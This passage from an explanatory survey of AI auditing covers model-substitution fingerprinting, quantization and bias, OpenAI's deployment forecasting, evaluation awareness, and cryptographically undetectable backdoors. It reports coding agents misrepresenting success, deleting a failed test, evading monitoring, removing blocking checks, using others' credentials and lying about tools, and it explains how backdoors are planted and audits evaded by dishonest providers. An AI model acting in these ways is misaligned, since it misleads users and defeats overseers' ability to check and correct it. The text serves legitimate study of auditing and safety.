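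Next, the auditor puts all the questions to the reference once more and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of 224 questions. Because this rate is only an estimate, KBF replaces it with a 99% upper confidence bound, which works out at about 4.4% here. Finally, the auditor questions the suspect endpoint. If $k$ of its $n$ valid answers don't match, and $p_0$ is the bound, the test computes

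$$p = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

and flags the endpoint if $p$ is below 0.05. For Sonnet, a relay with 5.4% mismatches passed and one with 13.4% failed.

In the controlled experiment, Fang and colleagues substituted 16 commercial models for one another. In 155 of the pairings, the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class, so a relay might try it. KBF flagged all 155. It flagged none of the 16 controls, which tested each model against its own fingerprint. Sixteen controls without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but Fang and colleagues ran another 28 in September 2026, also without a false alarm, which lowers the limit to about 7%. KBF was weaker at detecting substitutes more expensive than the advertised model, which few customers would complain about, and missed 13 of 85 such pairings.

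Fang and colleagues used KBF to test 28 endpoints on six real relay platforms, which they don't name, and it flagged seven. Six of those claimed to serve Claude models and one claimed to serve GLM-4.7. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. On one platform, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 gave mismatched answers to 48% of the questions, compared with 4% for the reference, but two of the flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. With a 5% error rate, 28 tests would produce one or two false alarms, though KBF's cautious bound should keep the real number lower.

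Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a lower and a higher price. KBF flagged five of the seven cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the flags.

### What the tests need

Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with Model Equality Testing after changing the endpoints' system prompts and temperatures, and in some cases adding retrieved documents. Both methods caught all 60 substitutions. In 30 trials with the genuine model, KBF raised no false alarms and Model Equality Testing raised 29.

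These "false alarms" are false only if the auditor wants to know which model is answering. Model Equality Testing checks whether the answers have the same distribution, and a hidden system prompt does change the answers. Fang and colleagues designed KBF to ignore such changes, and in their tests it also ignored compression, flagging none of nine quantized endpoints. A customer who suspects fraud will probably prefer KBF, but an auditor who wants to know whether an old safety test still applies may prefer Model Equality Testing because it is more sensitive, and a new system prompt or a 4-bit copy could change the behaviour the test measured.

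Neither method identifies the cause of a mismatch. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and compares how often it picks each. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost less than five cents on the four models they priced. They acknowledge that this test doesn't identify the cause either. It could be a substitute model, a hidden prompt, a tool or another change to the serving software.

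Above all, these tests need a trusted reference. An auditor can make one from public weights, but its setup has to match the endpoint's. Gao and colleagues had to use an older prompt template for Llama 3.1 because the standard one inserted the current date and the commercial endpoints apparently did not. With a closed model, the auditor has to trust somebody else's endpoint. Fang and colleagues' reference for Claude Opus 4.6 ran on Amazon Bedrock, and they reached it through OpenRouter, which is itself an intermediary. If a company changes the model behind its official endpoint, an honest relay's answers will change along with the reference, so comparing the two will not reveal the change.

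An endpoint's own earlier answers can solve that problem by serving as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Fang and colleagues did this in September 2026, when they questioned 11 endpoints again after 179 days. Ten still matched their old fingerprints, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A safety auditor could collect a fingerprint on the day of the test and compare the released model against it.

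A dishonest provider can try to beat any of these tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. KBF makes this harder, because the auditor can generate new questions and phrase them as ordinary requests. A provider can also substitute a cheap model for only some requests. In simulations with recorded answers, KBF used two rounds of questions and caught 95% of such cases only once the share of rerouted requests reached 15% to 34% for a budget model, or 22% to 55% for a model in the same class as the original. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass does not guarantee that a reseller is serving the model it advertises, because the test could compare only the sampled answers.

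### Whether the differences matter for safety

A customer who pays for one model and gets another has reason to complain, even if the answers are good. For a safety test, the substitution matters if it changes the behaviour that the test measured. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether quantization does this. Ferrara took versions of Qwen3.6-27B ranging from the original 16 bits per weight down to about one, and gave each version standard safety checks and open-ended questions in eight languages. Other language models judged whether the open-ended answers endorsed a stereotype.

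| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Avoids bias in multiple-choice answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotypes in open-ended answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotypes in open-ended answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

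*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an article about the results, gives examples of the open-ended questions. In one, a landlord mentions that some of the tenants behind on rent are students and some are middle-aged. The question doesn't call for a generalization about either group. But Claude Sonnet 5 classified about a quarter of the compressed models' answers to such questions as endorsing a stereotype, while the models kept passing the short safety checks.

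The evidence that compression caused the stereotypes is much weaker. Ferrara did not run these open-ended questions on the 16-bit model, so the experiment can't show whether the original gives fewer such answers. Among the compressed versions, the rate rose at every step when Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the one under test, judged the answers, but stayed roughly flat when Claude Sonnet 5 judged them. Ferrara calls the rise provisional, yet he writes in the abstract that the compressed model reaches users "measurably more biased", which he can't establish without testing the 16-bit model on the same questions.

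A second set of open-ended questions also gives some evidence of the rise. Between 5.2 and 2.8 bits, the rate of biased answers rose from 13.5% to 23.0% when an independent judge rated the answers, and from 3.5% to 21.9% when Qwen3-8B rated them. In a smaller test of five other models, any effect of compression was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ferrara's explanation is that compression rounds the weights, and these small errors shift the model's relative scores for possible continuations. If a harmless continuation leads by a margin $m$, and the rounding noise has a typical size $\sigma$, it loses that lead with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit of precision doubles $\sigma$. If the margin was eight times the noise, it is now four times the noise, and losing the lead is still very unlikely, at about 3 in 100,000. But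 if the margin was only equal to the noise, the probability rises from 16% to 31%.

Safety training directly reinforces refusals, which may give them wide margins, whereas Ferrara thinks it has never directly targeted stereotypes in open-ended answers. This theory is plausible, but it predicts more stereotypes with heavier compression, and his data leave that uncertain.

Other work that Ferrara cites gives stronger reasons to retest compressed models. Rath and Maliakkal found that 3-bit quantization made 6% to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers stereotypical. Hua and colleagues found that such changes often cancel out, so the average score can stay flat. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit quantization so that the model a user evaluates isn't the one they deploy. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also advises companies to test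 compressed models directly for safety, even when their general quality scores don't drop.

Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision of the model tested. The label on the file isn't enough, because the "2-bit" version of Qwen uses 2.8 bits per weight on average. His article says labels can be off by a factor of three to 14, but the discrepancy in its own measurements is 11% to 40%.

### Proving which model answered

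A cooperative provider could prove which model it ran, which statistical evidence cannot do. One way is to commit to a fixed set of weights and attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 6,000 times as many. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still considered the overhead substantial for large language models.

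Specialized hardware reduces performance less. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement about the software and data it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test code and the test questions into such an environment, so that the company can keep its weights secret and the auditor can keep the questions secret. The environment runs the test and signs the results, which go into a public registry. Users can then verify that they are using the model that passed. A prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1. In ordinary use, the company would also have to serve its customers from this kind of hardware, and everyone would have to trust the hardware's maker.

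Attestation could show that the served weights are the ones that were tested. It could also cover the system prompt, filters and other software if the signed statement included them. But it can't make up for poorly chosen test questions. A company could prove that its customers get the same 2.8-bit Qwen that passed its refusal and multiple-choice checks, and about a quarter of that model's answers to questions like Ferrara's could still contain stereotypes.

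## From test results to failures in real use: OpenAI's forecasts and comparisons

Even when customers get the same model that passed a test, the test covered only a tiny share of what they might type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any test can include only a sample of them. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot put a model in every environment it might encounter, and said that how well its measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Its researchers have published two attempts to check this against records of how people used its models. In one, they forecast a new model's failures by replaying old conversations, and in the other, they compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in real use.

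### How much a clean test rules out

A test of $N$ conversations without a failure only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To bring the limit down to one failure in 100 million, the tester would need 300 million conversations without a failure.

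Real tests often violate the assumptions behind this limit. The conversations have to be independent draws. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more information than 100 independent ones, for which the limit is 3%. The grader, usually another language model, has to detect failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, and the limit doesn't apply if someone searches for failures or has planted a hidden trigger.

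### Forecasting from near misses

The $3/N$ limit depends only on whether each answer failed, so it doesn't distinguish a query that nearly produced a harmful answer from one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict what will happen when people send far more queries than the tester did.

A model may answer the same query differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, gets a harmful answer three times out of 1,000 and a refusal the other 997 times. Its elicitation probability is 0.3%, so a tester who tried it once would very probably record a pass.

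Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest one tends to rise as the sample grows, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Then, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

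where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows several kinds of curve. The researchers chose this one partly by analogy with how language models improve in training, and partly because it fitted their data.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the single best query has one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Going from the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 queries, should shrink it to about 2.7, and one more, to 100,000, should shrink it to about 1.8. The best of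 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about one time in 60, although the 1,000-query test would almost certainly have produced none.

To test their method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some errors were much larger, so the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by an average factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

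A factor of 50 is a large error, but most of these probabilities were so small that the average error was less than two percentage points. A forecast this rough can still distinguish a risk of one in a billion from a risk of one in a thousand. Increasing the number of test queries to 1,000 reduced the average error to a factor of between 16 and 29.

A harmful answer that is rare for any one query can become likely over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In the experiments, the total risk was also sometimes high even though no single query often got a harmful answer.

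For most of these results, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful sentence, which requires grey-box access. A tester who sees only outputs has to send each query many times. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 and sometimes 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers in total. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would succeed more than half the time.

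They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, and forecasts matter most for those questions.

The largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test. A company that tests 1,000 queries and serves a billion would have to extend the line a thousand times further than the simulation did. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers.

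### Records of real cases

An auditor can look at what people have already asked a system instead of guessing what they will ask. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, argues for this in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She was responding to Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box auditors must rely on rules of thumb to choose their inputs. O'Neil says she uses all the historical data she can get, from companies or through regulators, and so sees how a system treated actual people.

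This is a good answer for many of the systems O'Neil audits. If a hiring tool scored 50,000 applicants last year and the auditor has every score, the auditor doesn't need to invent applicants or estimate the selection rates from a sample. O'Neil accepts that the records will not show which component caused an unfair result, but she thinks finding the cause is a job for engineers.

Records are less useful for questions about a system's future. They can't show how the tool would treat kinds of people who have never applied, or whether next month's version will behave the same way. Someone also has to give the auditor the records, which is more access than just being able to send queries.

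*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and edit software with tools. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about the same share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. Such a study can give realistic failure rates, but only after people have started to use the agents.

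### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A model has no record of real use before its release. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that partly addresses this problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

OpenAI's researchers start with conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before, and a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks them for 20 known kinds. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the rates.

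The simulation covers only one answer at a time, so it can miss problems that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials. It would also require a model to play the user, and models are not very good at this. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a Carnegie Mellon experiment in which 451 people and 31 simulators played customers of an airline or a shop. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The customer-service agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

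Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore apply to a large part of ChatGPT's use, but not all of it.

### How the forecasts did

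Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine kinds of forbidden content, they checked whether each method would have predicted if its rate rose or fell from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%).

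Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. It had found no such failures in any of the models, so it predicted no change, but the real rate rose or fell severalfold each time. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation's lead was much narrower, with 20 of 27 cases right compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

For GPT-5.4, they also tested how close the forecasts came to the actual rates. The table shows some of the results, as incidents per 100,000 answers:

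| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 was very accurate, and probably no one could have made it from GPT-5.2's record alone. But over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same. It came closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

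Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, giving the more accurate forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is encouraging, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change that much. If it trusts the simulation in every category, it will also get false alarms and false reassurance about rates that stay roughly the same.

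The researchers registered their forecasts publicly before the release in March. They revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. None of the three versions beat the no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin. The final version beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

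### A 21-fold error and its cause

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The forecasts could have been wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 different questions from the ones they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran the model differently from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Both the model and the questions then matched, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come mainly from how the simulation ran the model. This explained most of the error on calculator hacking and most of the other large errors. If the simulation had run the model exactly as ChatGPT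 did, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was that the tests generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, a forecast meant to solve the coverage problem went wrong mostly because of a configuration mismatch, even though OpenAI was testing its own model with its own users' messages.

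Changes in what users ask still matter. For the three earlier models, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating the system prompt in those weeks, so changes in what users asked may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations, not those from a longer period.

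Tools are the other difficulty. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one session, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on OpenAI employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge saw a real ending and a simulated one, and tried to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

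### Failures too rare or too new to forecast

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before that release if they had been running it then. They rightly call this limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common fault.

OpenAI checked about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The $3/N$ formula would give an upper limit of about one in 230,000 on the rate of any single new kind. OpenAI's own limit is weaker, about one in 35,000, because it allows for several new kinds at once and assumes that the audit could miss any kind that appeared fewer than ten times. Even this limit assumes that the audit always catches a kind that appears ten times or more.

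Something that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI also searches for rare failures. In its December account, it describes giving "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A search like this can prove that a failure is possible, and may find it long before a random sample would, but it can't show how often the failure will happen because the agents choose situations that are likely to cause trouble.

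Old conversations are also a poor guide to how a model with new abilities will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before letting some employees use the model again. Williams and colleagues had warned a month earlier that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

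### What outsiders can do with public chats

Few people outside OpenAI can replay ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of three newer models, the researchers took 100,000 of these chats and had the model rewrite the last answer.

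The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are better than one might expect, given that the data was up to three years old and came from users of much weaker models.

Outsiders also can't read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which OpenAI's graders could see. Some of the tracked faults are hard to define without it. A "fabricated fact", for instance, is a statement that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Without the reasoning, the average error on such faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

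An outsider who can query a new model could therefore get a rough forecast using only a public dataset and a good grader. But Williams and colleagues could measure the forecasts' errors only because they had the real rates. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may be a worse guide to other companies' products, and an outsider would have no way to check.

### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations are also useful as test material because they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual to pass, or hide an ability so that its developers will release it or watch it less closely. Its test results are then a poor guide to its behavior in real use.

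In 2025, models were already fairly good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models also mistook real conversations for tests too often.

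Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, using its own transcripts. They also used monitors to check its chain of thought for signs of evaluation awareness and of "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions a test of its alignment | Metagaming |
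|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Scheming means that a model secretly pursues its own aims, and reward hacking means that it gets a good score by a trick instead of doing the task. When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of these as tests, but it said so unprompted much less often. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". The simulation had almost none of these clues because real users had written the messages.

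A monitor can count only what a model writes down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The problem also seems to be growing. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The simulation's advantage may not last where tools are involved, because OpenAI acknowledged in December that a small inconsistency in a simulated tool's reply can reveal the simulation to the model.

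### Six models in a test and at work

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, used OpenAI's own records to study how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and in which direction. They compared six models' results on a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test checks whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised Codex sessions, and gives most of the figures.

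Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave well in tests and worse when they think nobody is checking. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

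The likely explanation is that the models often noticed the test but misjudged its purpose. For example, a coding agent might open a file and find a note telling it not to touch a certain database. If the agent takes the note as a genuine warning, it should obey. But many safety tests check whether agents can resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material they read). An agent that thinks it is taking one of those tests may ignore the note in order to pass, and so fail the actual test.

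The results fit this account. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of those where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Its overall success rate was 46.1%.

These figures alone could mislead, because a confusing warning might cause both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, while telling them a wrong one lowered it. This is much better evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose change behaviour, and that awareness of being tested may matter little without such beliefs.

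It is less certain how much of the gap this explains. Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match the test cases to real ones. If the warnings in real sessions were clearer or easier to obey, the models would have done better there even without evaluation awareness. The largest gaps appeared in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which supports the explanation, but the pattern rests on only six models.

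The gap may not run in the same direction elsewhere. If a test's purpose is easy to guess, the same habit could make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI says it is starting to track the gap directly.

The test was still of some use for comparing models, since those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's December account. But the gap between test results and real use varied so much between models that nobody could turn a test score into a real success rate by adding a fixed number of points. If an outsider saw a model respect 46% of the warnings in such a test, and its gap lay within the range that Hsu and Arnesen found, the model could respect anywhere from 56% to more than 80% of warnings in real use.

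## Hidden triggers that queries cannot find

The failures that OpenAI forecast and counted were accidents, and a large enough sample of ordinary conversations would have included them. Someone who wants a model to fail on command can choose an input that no ordinary user would send, which makes the coverage problem much harder.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications that it withheld. But the company could build in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. It could then sell this trick to applicants. The bank's accuracy check would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because ordinary applications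 don't contain the right digits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that choosing queries more cleverly wouldn't help either, provided a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

### A backdoor with a cryptographic lock

The proof uses digital signatures, which are normally used to show that a message or software update really comes from its supposed sender. The signer has two keys. The secret key turns a message into a signature, a string of digits that fits that message. The public key lets anyone check whether a signature fits, but doesn't help them make one. Without the secret key, even someone who has seen valid signatures on many messages they chose can't, in practice, sign a new message.

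The dishonest company starts with a normal classifier $h$ and adds a signature check. The altered classifier $\tilde h$ treats one part of each application as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the company's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Applications practically never pass the check by accident, so $\tilde h$ normally gives the same answers as $h$. The company has the secret key, so it can sign any application.

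A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient procedure can use queries to find an input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ give different answers, except with negligible probability. Suppose a tester had such a procedure for this backdoor. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that pass the signature check, so any input the procedure finds must contain a valid signature. A forger could then build $\tilde h$ from the public key alone, run the procedure on it, and read a valid signature off the result without the secret key. Any efficient way to find the backdoor would therefore break the signature scheme.

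Breaking a scheme with the common security level of 128 bits takes about $2^{128}$ steps, or about $10^{22}$ years at a billion steps per second. The $3/N$ limit from the previous section would still hold for ordinary applicants, but it wouldn't cover the company's customers, because their applications contain the hidden trigger.

If the bank caught one manipulated application, it would have proof that the backdoor existed, but it still couldn't produce a second manipulated application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability. Further training might not remove the backdoor. They show how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

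White-box access would only partly help the bank. Someone who read the classifier's code still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the code contains only the public key. But they might well notice a signature check, which has no place in a loan classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check, but they show that a small neural network can carry out some signature checks, which would be harder to spot inside a large network.

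### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but too hard to reverse in practice. Nearly all cryptographers believe this, and much of modern cryptography depends on it, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also covers only testers with realistic computing power, since a tester with unlimited power could try every possible signature.

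The more important condition is that the attacker controls the finished model. The theorem describes what a malicious trainer could do. It gives no reason to think that honest training produces such backdoors, and it doesn't estimate how many models contain one. Ordinary failures have no secret key to protect them. For instance, the meaningless strings that Casper and colleagues describe work for anyone who finds them.

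A black-box test that finds no problems is therefore still useful evidence about ordinary faults in a model from a trusted developer. But if the bank doesn't trust the company that trained its classifier, no practical number of queries can rule out a backdoor.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, for some simple kinds of model, a backdoor can be hidden even from an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. No efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They call this white-box undetectability.

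One of their examples uses a learning method called random Fourier features. The network has a single hidden layer with random weights $g_i$, which training never changes. Training sets only the final weights $w_i$, and the classifier's answer is the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the input and the $b_i$ are random offsets. An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a bell curve. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and turns a yes into a no. To detect the pattern, the auditor would have to solve a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems behind some newer kinds of encryption.

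The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So the bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company had run the right training program on the right data, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that they were generated honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such proofs take much more computing than the training alone, and this approach is much harder to apply when a client is paying for expertise as well as computing power.

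Unlike the signature backdoor, this one lets anyone who sees an application before and after the change subtract one from the other and use the difference on any other application. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. In 2022, it was an open question whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training.

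Even so, the result means that no efficient white-box inspection method can certify every model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors, because any such method would fail on these simple networks.

An attacker who can only poison the training data, by adding harmful examples, has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted this way can't have the protection of a digital signature. A poisoned model learns from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model.

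Kaneko confirmed this pattern in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both performed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a black-box tester lacks. Kaneko suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or an incident investigation. So the theorem might help defenders reconstruct a poisoned backdoor after somebody has used it, but it doesn't help them find it beforehand.

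### Sleeper Agents

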